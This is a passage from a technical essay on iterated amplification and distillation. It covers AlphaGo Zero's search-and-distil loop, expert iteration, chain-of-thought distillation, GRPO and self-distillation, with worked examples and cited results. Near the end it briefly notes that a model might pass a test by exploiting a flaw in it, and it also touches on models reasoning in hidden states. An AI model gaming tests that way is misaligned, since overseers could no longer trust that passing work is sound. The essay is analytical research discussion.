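Christiano and colleagues wrote H as a program, so every step of its method was explicit from the beginning. Because H used no tacit skill, the results are not evidence for or against the objection from tacit knowledge. The researchers also acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate messy human decompositions.

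Christiano and colleagues expect the saving in outside supervision to carry over to realistic tasks. They reason that splitting a question with X's help must be easier than solving it alone. This is plainly true in one sense, since a worker who can solve the whole problem can ignore X and write down the answer. But a useful split may be harder to find than the answer. The code reviewer, for instance, cannot say which subquestions her judgment depends on. If she served as H, H′ would have to learn her judgment directly, which would take far more than a few thousand records. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model.

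It also requires only that the subanswers help at least slightly. If ten copies of X do 10% better together than one copy alone, X can learn from the group, and the next round starts from a better X. This is a good reply to the objection that splitting a problem is inefficient, but it doesn't address the objection that, for certain kinds of judgment, ten people in separate rooms do no better than one.

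The tasks were also favourable to distillation. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that each decomposition broke a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, and that a separate model was trained from scratch for each task. They add that a network cannot in general compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one call. For example, workers can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue until only single digits and multiplications by 10 remain. But a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, so if X is such a network, even correct answers from the amplified system won't teach it the skill.

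### Attempts to take the method further

Evans and colleagues called the 2018 paper the only implementation of iterated amplification at the time. They proposed three projects and invited others to join, but were not working on the projects themselves. One would apply the method to school mathematics, with questions such as finding the derivative of f at x = 1 when f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ and g(y) = y − 2. A worker could ask for f as a polynomial, 3x³ + x² − 2x, then its derivative, 9x² + 2x − 2, and then the derivative's value at 1, which is 9. An ordinary transformer answered 76% of such questions correctly, but only 50% when the quantities went beyond its training range, which left room for amplification to help. The decompositions could come from a program or from people. Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual way of solving problems would produce the most useful decompositions,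 and suggested training experts to write better ones.

Another project would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs and try to distil long computations into one call. The third project concerned questions on which distillation fails. X would estimate its confidence, answer easy questions directly and leave the rest to the slower amplified system. This design allows for the possibility that some of the workers' ability will never fit into X's weights.

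All these plans assume that H makes few mistakes. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn asked when amplifying an unreliable H raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. Christiano funded the work. The original code wasn't written for other researchers to run, so Möhn and William Saunders adapted it, and Möhn added a way to inject errors into H's answers. He reported that a very small model needed about 4,000 training steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on permutation powering, which partly confirms the 2018 result.

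In Möhn's first experiments with errors, X became more reliable than the amplified system whose answers it was trained on. In the 2018 experiments X had always been less accurate than the amplified system, but H made no mistakes there, so training had none to average out. If Möhn's injected errors were random, his finding fits the earlier example of the careless novice, and X acquired no skill that H lacked. Möhn thought that experiments with such a small model on easy tasks could offer few insights, and he left alignment research in 2020.

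There seems to have been no direct replication in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), has no worker to split problems. It first trained a small transformer on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Each round's new answers come from the model's own generalisation, so the method relies on a trained model often being right on problems slightly harder than those it has seen.

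The derivation behind the relocation claim excludes this, because it treats X as a perfect copy that adds nothing. But addition is an easy test, since the rule for carrying is the same at every digit. On multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, the model's errors accumulated from round to round until progress stopped, unless Lee and colleagues filtered its answers by length or by majority vote. Generalisation can therefore extend a regular rule a long way, but it needs some check on the results, which H provides in iterated amplification.

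With real tasks, H's contribution can go wrong before X learns anything. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Which tasks people can usefully decompose remains an open problem, according to the paper. If X trained on answers from that experiment, it would learn to overlook the same suspicious behaviour, while answering faster than people could by delegating subtasks.

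## AlphaGo Zero, where a network learns from its own search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had first trained that version on thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none, so its skill did not come from human players.

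*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses AlphaGo Zero to introduce Christiano's method. The program runs its network many times during a search, which finds better moves than a single run would (amplification). The network then trains to predict the result of the search directly (distillation). A fixed search algorithm takes the place of H.

### Ten simulations

DeepMind soon generalised the program into AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the network with weights θ takes a position s and returns two things:

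(p, v) = f(s; θ)

Here p gives a probability for each legal move, and v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search consists of many simulations, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, and repeat this at each new position until the search reaches one that it has not examined before.
2. Run the network on that position to get v and the probabilities of the next moves. If the game is over there, use the actual result instead of v.
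3. Carry the value back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value Q now includes the new value, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

The score of a move a is

Q(a) + k P(a) √n / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of visits it has had, n is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and k is a constant. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, this rule steers the search towards moves with a high value, a high probability and few visits.

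Suppose there are two legal moves. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, but B is better: simulations through B return 0.5 and simulations through A return 0. Let k be 1, and count the network's first look at the position as one visit. The first two simulations follow A because of its high probability. The second part of A's score has then shrunk enough for the third simulation to try B, and the 0.5 it returns draws most of the later simulations the same way. After ten simulations A has three visits and B has seven. (Real searches are much longer, and the values change as they go deeper.)

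The shares of visits, 0.3 and 0.7, become the network's training target, written π. If the network learns to match them, it will give B a probability of 0.7 the next time. Starting from those probabilities, ten simulations give B nine visits and A one. The second search doesn't have to rediscover B, so it can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

The search and the network exchange only positions and numbers. The values v and p contain no reasons why one position is better than another, but the search can still combine them into a better choice. In the terms used for human workers, the network's evaluation is a cognitive primitive. Training improves this primitive in each round, which a tree of workers with fixed abilities can't do.

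### What the loss function teaches

After each game, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game for the player to move, the sum runs over the legal moves, and λ is a small constant.

The sum trains the network to imitate the search. With p = (0.7, 0.3) and π = (0.3, 0.7), it adds 0.95 to the loss, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when p equals π. This is distillation in Hinton's sense, with the search as the teacher, so a single position gives the network information about how much more weight the search gave to B than to A.

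Reducing the squared difference between z and v trains the network to judge positions by how games end. If v was 0.5 and the player then lost, z is −1 and the squared error is 2.25. Suppose B is a bad move that the network had overrated. By now the network may give B a probability of 0.9, but the player keeps losing after playing it, so training lowers the value of the resulting position from 0.5 to −0.6. The next ten simulations give A six visits and B four, so π favours A again.

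The last term, λ times the sum of the squared weights, contains no information about Go. It keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to fit chance features of particular games.

### Expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero is one case of expert iteration, a general method that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The method uses a slow expert, usually a tree search, and a fast apprentice, usually a neural network. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert chooses a move in each, and a new apprentice trains on those choices. The next expert is a search that uses the new apprentice. The researchers compare the apprentice to human intuition and the expert to deliberate reasoning, and suggest that people also improve their intuitions through repeated deep study.

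They tested the distillation step separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their first expert had no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves. Using the same 100,000 positions, they trained one network on the moves the expert chose and another on its visit shares, the share of simulations that tried each move. Both networks failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, which means an expected score of about 57% against the other. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can be less accurate on unimportant choices and more accurate on critical ones.

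After training on another 300,000 decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. One pass through the network therefore played about as well as 10,000 simulations of this fairly weak search. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the original raised its win rate only to 56%. In terms of Nguyen's condition for a worthwhile round, amplification gained a great deal here while distillation lost almost nothing.

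Anthony and colleagues treat the expert's strength in each round as an upper bound on the apprentice's. The relocation claim has the same form. In expert iteration the bound keeps rising because each better apprentice makes a better expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between working out how well a way of acting performs and changing it where another action would do better. Expert iteration is approximate because the network has to generalise from the positions it has seen.

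### How much one pass holds

The 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero gives the full program an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the network always played its most probable move and was rated 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the professional Fan Hui, was rated 3,144 with search. One pass through the network was therefore enough to play almost as well as a program that could beat a professional. But if the Elo formula holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

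KataGo, a later Go program, shows how quickly search adds strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated that its network without search rates about 2,738 on a scale for human players, the level of a weak professional. With eight simulations per move, the estimate rises to about 3,063, which is among the world's top 500, and with 512 it rises to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. DeepMind used a different scale, so these ratings can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's. In 2021, *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* stated that every superhuman Go program so far had relied on some form of tree search.

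Although the network had trained to predict the results of its own searches, it still played far worse without search. Evans and colleagues warned of this limit on compression. A search can also work out the exact consequences of a single position, whereas a network has to use the same weights for all positions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives this as the reason a modest amount of extra search in Hex can replace a lot of extra training.

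But a better network also makes the search stronger, so the gap does not measure a fixed remainder that distillation can never reach. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) examined the gap in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, search stayed ahead of the network alone throughout training, which gave the network better play to learn from. Longer searches brought much larger gains in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that a single pass through the network captures less of a process when success depends on precise planning.

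Part of the gap also comes from how the network is trained. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested AlphaZero against a perfect opponent and found that it played considerably worse without search. A modified training method, VISA-VIS, also reached perfect play with search, but its network was significantly stronger without it. AlphaZero's network only has to be good enough for a search with many simulations to play well, so it can fail to learn the right move in some positions. Its rating without search therefore measures what this network learned, and another network might learn to play better without search.

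For example, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network with 270 million weights on chess positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a chess program that relies on search, had scored the legal moves in those positions, which gave about 15 billion training examples. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and outperformed AlphaZero's network used without search. It does not look ahead, though it runs once for each legal move to compare them. The researchers later concluded that a perfect copy of Stockfish was still out of reach.

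This network was trained without a loop or games of its own, so all its targets came from Stockfish's search. Stockfish can output every line of play it examined, but the network has no such record to explain its judgment, even when it chooses the same move.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People have long learned some of what game-playing networks discover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned by playing against itself. One version trained on 1.5 million games and played nearly as well as the former world champion Bill Robertie. It also found new positional strategies, which human players then adopted.

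AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge too. During training it independently discovered the twelve most common human chess openings. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of its knowledge that humans do not share. They searched the network's internal activity for candidate concepts, which were patterns that distinguished AlphaZero's preferred lines of play from weaker alternatives. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and another network could learn it from example positions.

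Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than in the first stage. The group was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

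The grandmasters learned much as Polanyi's apprentice does, by working out for themselves what the examples had in common. If their improvement reflects AlphaZero's concepts, then knowledge in a network's weights can be passed to people without anyone putting it into words. This weakens the objection to factored cognition, because workers can also send each other examples, and a chess position and a line of moves fit easily into a message.

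But a grandmaster has decades of chess experience, which is why a few positions can teach her a new pattern. A worker with 15 minutes and no background in chess could learn almost nothing from the same message. Schut and colleagues also selected the concepts for being teachable, so we can infer little from their result about what else is in AlphaZero's weights, which may include patterns that no small set of examples can convey.

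### Wins and losses

Christiano and colleagues call the lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and expert iteration. AlphaGo Zero's rule for scoring moves shows why such an objective matters. Suppose AlphaGo Zero trained without z, its searches never reached the end of a game, and v was 0 for every position. Every Q would also be 0, so the search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gave. The target π would be almost the same as p, so training would change almost nothing, and a network that played at random would keep doing so. That network would also meet the description of a finished network in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which is one that can't learn anything further about how the search will change its probabilities.

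The loop could also settle on a mistake. In the example with two moves, an inflated value for B made the search favour B, the network learned to favour B, and the next search favoured it even more strongly. The network and search agreed more with every round, although both were wrong. Only the lost games counteracted this. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* states that search improves the network's choices as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

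In AlphaGo Zero, game results also decided which network to keep. Each new network played against the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games, so a bad round of distillation could not spoil the games used for the next round of training. AlphaZero later dropped this test and updated a single network continuously, but it still learned from the result of every game.

Mathematical guarantees for this kind of loop also rely on outside rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Howard's proof that each round of exact policy iteration improves the policy until it is the best possible, which takes finitely many rounds. The proof assumes complete knowledge of each action's results and rewards. The rules of Go provide both, since they determine the position after every move and the winner at the end.

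In iterated amplification, the worker's judgment has to take the place of z. If the worker overrates a certain kind of answer, the amplified system will produce more such answers, X will learn them, and the worker will see her own preference confirmed in the next round. H's reliable lookups reduced this danger in the 2018 experiments, but a worker weighing the risks in a design document has few reliable facts to look up.

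Even a loop with an outside check can miss serious faults. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained opponents that could beat KataGo running at superhuman settings. These opponents did not play Go well, but won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Self-play corrects the network in the positions that self-play produces, and an unusual opponent can steer the game into other positions. Without the game result z, the network would not get this correction even in ordinary positions.

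AlphaGo Zero therefore violates the relocation claim's fourth premise, that no outside data enters. Also, a tree of message-passing workers who know only the rules could in principle play Go perfectly. A worker whose game has ended reports who won. Every other worker asks about the position after each legal move, and reports a win for the player to move if any of those positions is won for that player. Each answer takes one word, and the worker at the top learns which moves win. The tree is far too large to build, but none of its workers needs any intuition about the game.

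AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that distillation can turn a long calculation into a judgment that no one can state. It doesn't show that a loop can develop a judgment when no tree of workers could reach the answer. In the code reviewer's case, there is no final position from which fixed rules determine whether a program was hard to maintain. Some programming tasks come close, because a test either passes or fails, and language models can train on such results. For maintainability, the nearest equivalent of z is the record of repairs, which takes five years to collect.

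## Language models trained on the results of their own longer reasoning

A language model can do something like AlphaGo Zero's search by writing out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning), or a program can call the model several times and combine the replies. Both methods often produce better answers than the model gives immediately, and its developers can then train it on the results. A fixed prompt or a short program takes the place of H.

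### Showing the steps or only the answer

Let x be a question, z the written steps and y the final answer. Developers can train the model on the whole text, which raises

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

or they can discard the steps and raise log p(y | x) alone. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. A model that trains on the steps learns to write similar ones for new problems. The bare pair "12 × 34, 408" contains neither product, so the network has to find its own way from the question to the answer.

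Written steps are messages, and a model trained on them learns to write such messages to itself. Anything an expert could not write down is missing from z, although her choice of each next step may still reflect judgment she never explains. Bare answers are more like the code reviewer's 10,000 verdicts. Training on bare answers is also closer to iterated amplification, because X in the 2018 experiments was trained on them too.

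### Five tasks without the steps

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, work on each question by a slow method. They then discarded everything except the final answer and trained the same model to give that answer directly.

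They did not check examples against known correct answers, so they needed another way to remove bad ones. On most tasks they sampled several answers and kept the majority answer. On the judging task they changed the order of the options and dropped the example if the model's choice changed.

| Task | Slow method | Direct answer | Slow method's answer | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
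| Join the last letters of some words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin is after some flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer a trivia question that comes with a misleading opinion | Rewrite the question without the opinion, then answer | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge which of two replies is better | Score the replies on separate criteria, then average | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
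| Solve a school mathematics problem | Write out the steps | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The percentages show accuracy, except in the judging task, where they show agreement with human verdicts.

On the letter task, the distilled model did far better than the method that produced its training data. The majority vote accounts for some of the difference, since accuracy fell to 87.5% when Yu and colleagues left it out. But training on a vote among the model's quick answers, without any rephrasing, also raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. The main training run made three updates on at most 200 examples, which is very little for learning a new skill. Llama could probably already pick out last letters, and the examples mostly taught it to do so when asked. This matches the earlier case of a student whose pretraining supplies what its teacher lacks.

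The judging task most resembles Amplify^H(X), because one call splits up a question and others answer the parts. The first call lists criteria for a good reply, such as relevance and accuracy. Separate calls then judge the replies on one criterion each, without access to each other's results, and the program averages the scores. The distilled model used four tokens per comparison, compared with about 2,100 for the full procedure, and agreed with people more often. On MT-bench, a set of questions from a different source, it agreed with people 72% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the full procedure.

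Much of this improvement probably came from the filter, which limited the training data to comparisons where the slow method picked the same winner whichever reply came first. Llama often favoured a reply because of its position. When it judged directly, 57% of its verdicts were inconsistent when the replies swapped places. This fell to 30% with the slow method and 12% with the distilled model. Anyone can state the rule that order should not matter, so this part of the gain did not depend on tacit knowledge.

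The researchers also trained one copy of the model on the slow method's written evaluations and verdicts, and another on the verdicts alone. The copy trained on verdicts alone did at least as well in seven of the eight MT-bench categories, so the network did not need to be trained on the written evaluations to learn to judge. In mathematics, that copy agreed with human experts 77% of the time, against 68% for the other.

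Yu and colleagues built a training set of 7,461 answers to mathematics problems by voting over ten written solutions to each problem. Of these answers, 57% were right, but an answer such as "18" doesn't show which quantities to multiply or add. The distilled model still solved only 7% of new problems, about as many as Llama could before distillation.

### Removing the steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had more success by removing the steps gradually. They first trained a model to write out all the steps of a calculation. They then kept training the model while deleting tokens from the beginning of the steps, usually eight for each pass through the training data, until only questions and answers remained. Given 12 × 34, the model first writes 48 + 360 before it answers 408. Later it writes only part of this, and at the end it writes 408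 immediately.

The researchers used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights. When they trained it directly on about 808,000 multiplication problems with only the final answers, it solved 29% of problems with four-digit numbers and none with nine-digit numbers. When they instead included the intermediate steps and gradually removed them during training, it solved 99% of the nine-digit problems without writing any steps. It was then about eleven times faster than a model that wrote the steps.

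The two versions had the same network and answered the same questions in the same form. GPT-2 Small therefore had enough capacity for nine-digit multiplication, but it did not learn to do this from training on bare answers. Evans and colleagues' warning about multiplying large numbers in one call was too strong for networks of this size, although GPT-2 Small runs once for each digit of the answer.

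An earlier approach, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to predict a teacher's hidden states, the numbers inside the teacher's network as it wrote the steps. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, this worked for 97% of four-digit problems but only 10% of five-digit ones. Removing the steps gradually worked better but was fragile. Training failed on seven-digit problems when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Of two other runs that differed only in their random starting point, one learned nine-digit multiplication and the other never recovered after its accuracy collapsed.

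They also tested Mistral 7B, a larger model, on the school mathematics problems. It solved 38% after training on bare answers, 51% after gradual removal and 68% when it could write out its steps. So training on the steps helped even though the model no longer wrote them, but at least a third of the benefit of written reasoning over bare answers was still lost.

These results offer limited help with tacit knowledge, because someone has to supply the steps before they can be removed. For multiplication, a script can generate the steps using the method taught at school. There is no such script for the code reviewer's judgments, so a model that learns from her has only her answers to learn from.

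### Why one pass is sometimes too short

A network with L layers can perform at most L operations in sequence before it produces a token, because each layer uses the output of the one below. If it writes T tokens of reasoning first, each becomes input for the next pass, which allows up to L(T + 1) operations in sequence. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the written steps for a nine-digit multiplication take about 246 tokens, so writing them allows almost 3,000 sequential operations before the answer, compared with 12 without them.

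The model can still multiply without the written steps because much of the work can happen in parallel. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 single-digit products, none of which depends on another. Repeated doubling was a similar shortcut for the permutations in the 2018 experiments.

Some calculations seem to have no such shortcut. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors are secret, and repeat this a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so a network with a hundred layers cannot do the calculation in one pass, however many examples it trains on. A chain of workers could do it easily, because each would pass on only one number. This reverses the usual objection to factored cognition, because workers exchanging messages can do a task that a single pass through the weights cannot.

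Depth does not explain every failure. GPT-2 Small could not learn to do eleven-digit multiplication without writing out any steps, and the result was similar when the researchers arranged the steps as a tree, which shortens the longest chain of additions. The network may have lacked room for intermediate results, or training may not have found a method that would have fitted. When the model still wrote out some of the steps, it solved over 70% of these problems at four times the speed of full written reasoning. Evans and colleagues had suggested a similar compromise, in which the hardest questions are left to the slower amplified system.

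### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2024, developers have mostly kept the written steps and trained models to reason better in them. The standard method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

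Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe the widely used version called GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. A correct solution earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the others. Every token in a solution receives the same value, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer. If all eight solutions are correct or all are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

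This has the form of amplification and distillation. The amplification step, writing eight solutions and picking out the correct ones, is slower than a single attempt but works better. The distillation step trains the model to make a single attempt more like the correct solutions. A model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem needs eight attempts on average, and if training raises that chance to three in four, it needs about 1.3.

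But the check uses outside data, like the result of a game of Go, so the relocation claim does not apply. A solution counts as correct because it matches a known answer or passes a test, and no worker has to find the reasoning convincing. A model can also pick up habits that nobody has described or noticed. If it succeeds more often when it tries a small case first, training will strengthen that habit.

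### Copying the result is cheaper than finding it

Once a model has learned a skill through reinforcement learning, another model can learn it by imitation. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* claims that this is "much, much cheaper" than the original reinforcement learning, especially when the student is the base model that the training started from. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, does not support the claim with an experiment, but there is a plausible reason for it. If only one attempt in fifty succeeds early in training, reinforcement learning needs about fifty attempts to find one good example, whereas the finished model can supply one almost every time.

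Redwood is less sure about copying abilities that come from pretraining. It expects this to take less computation than the original training, but doesn't know whether, for example, distillation from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the computation. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge about the world, which a student would have to learn from the examples its teacher generates.

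The efficiency of distillation also depends on the model reasoning in readable text. Redwood points out that a model may come to reason mostly in hidden states, called "neuralese". Distilling such a model from its inputs and outputs alone would probably be much less efficient, because the student would have to learn more processing that it can't see. GPT-2 Small's trouble with answers that lack written reasoning shows how large this difference can be.

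If Redwood is right about reinforcement learning, producing good examples takes most of the effort, and training another model on them is comparatively easy. This agrees with the relocation claim about where the difficulty lies, even though the skill came from outside rewards.

### A teacher that has read the solution

A student trained only to imitate its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, yet it has to continue from them once it works alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher estimates at each token which continuations are likely. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use this method to train small models and to merge several specialist models into one. Merging can combine the skills of a mathematics model and a programming model in the same weights without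 either having to explain its skill in a message. However, the specialists don't work on a question together, so merging alone cannot supply an answer that none of them could have found.

On-policy self-distillation, or OPSD, needs no separate teacher. Zhao and colleagues use one model in two roles. The student receives only the problem, and the teacher also receives a reference solution. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training reduces

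Σₙ D(p(· | x, s, ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ₋₁))

where s is the reference solution, ŷ is the student's attempt and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5, and the student has written "6x +". If the student gives "2" and "5" a probability of 50% each and the teacher gives "2" a probability of 90%, then D, as usually measured, is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. D is zero where the two agree. The student is therefore corrected most strongly where the solution makes a difference, whereas GRPO treats every token alike.

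Amplification usually gives X more copies or more time. Here the model instead gets information that it won't have when it is used. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on up to 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three competitions. The scores below are averages over the three competitions.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, best score | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best score |
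|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion weights | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD was clearly better than GRPO only for the smallest model. For the other two, which method scored higher depends on whether the comparison uses OPSD's best score or its score after 100 steps. But OPSD required the student to generate far less text, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with GRPO's eight attempts of up to about 16,000 tokens each.

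Imitating the reference solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' brevity, because models that copied them also began to reason more briefly. The solutions came from a more powerful language model, so the method requires problems that have already been solved.

### What the solution adds

Adhinarta and colleagues doubt that the solution adds much, because they found little difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without it in the prompt. In the OPSD experiments, the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes long reflective reasoning, while the student used the mode that answers more directly. The researchers conclude that the student mostly learned the teacher's style of thinking, which the same weights could already produce.

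They also tested SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), in which the teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts and any error messages from the tests. In earlier evaluations, SDPO had scored 7.6% higher than GRPO on programming problems. But the models in those evaluations had trained on the same problems, with half of the test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

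On the new problems, GRPO raised the scores of three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. On the training problems, SDPO raised scores by 17 to 18 points, even with unfamiliar test cases. The models trained with SDPO had mostly learned solutions to particular problems, and they produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem than the models trained with GRPO.

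The same thing happened across subjects. After SDPO training on chemistry questions, an 8-billion-weight model improved from 41% to 78% in chemistry but fell from 59% to 47% in physics. GRPO raised the chemistry score less, to 69%, but the physics score stayed nearly the same, at 60%.

One reason may be that a good teacher for this purpose should have no preference among correct solutions. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes solution y, and R(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal teacher gives y a probability proportional to

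π(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where β controls how strongly the teacher favours correct solutions. If β is 1 and the model is right 20% of the time, the ideal teacher is right about 40% of the time. It raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that learning from such a teacher moves the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. A teacher that has read one particular solution may instead favour attempts that resemble it. On the Qwen3 models, the updates from both OPSD and SDPO matched the direction of reinforcement learning less well than GRPO's did, and they often pointed away from what would have helped on new problems.

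Other researchers had noticed that a teacher with the solution rarely writes words such as "wait" or "perhaps". It doesn't need to search, so it doesn't show how to recover from a mistake, and a student that imitates it may stop checking its own work. A worked solution similarly leaves out much of the skill that went into finding it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) is one of several recent papers on what access to a solution contributes.

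Even if OPSD worked perfectly, it would still depend on someone or something to produce good reference solutions. People can't write them for every hard problem. A model could keep trying until it passed a test and then use that attempt as the reference solution, but if it passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, the teacher would favor the same trick.

### Why laboratories use rewards

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI alignment for many years, wondered whether the popularity of reinforcement learning says something about iterated amplification. Language models have trained on almost everything people have written. If they could become arbitrarily capable by reasoning and learning from the results, companies would have less need for checkable rewards. He suggested three possible explanations:

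1. Language models have a flaw in their design or training that prevents it.
2. Human reasoning is too weak, in which case HCH would never have worked either.
3. No reasoner can reach arbitrary levels of ability through repeated reasoning alone.

One person replied that all three may play a part but that the third sets the limit for HCH. Reasoning can make better use of evidence but cannot replace missing evidence. Observing the world also often takes much less work than deducing what it must be like. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until even a perfect reasoner cannot make a useful forecast. The same limit applies to the last 100 programs in the earlier example, because reviewers cannot find faults in a library by thinking harder about code they have never seen.

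This argument is strong for programs and weather, but it explains less of what laboratories do. They use checkable rewards mainly in mathematics and programming, where the problem often contains everything needed to answer it. A perfect reasoner would need no reward to solve a competition problem. Rewards help because current models make mistakes they do not reliably detect, which points to the first explanation. Yu and colleagues' experiment fits this, although it used a model from 2023. Voting over ten written solutions raised Llama's score in school mathematics only from 53% to 59%, because a vote cannot correct a mistake most of the attempts share.

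Laboratories' choices are also weak evidence that amplification cannot work. A company has little reason to build a tree of workers to judge an answer that a program can easily check. Tasks without such a check would be more informative, and success in mathematics provides little evidence about them.

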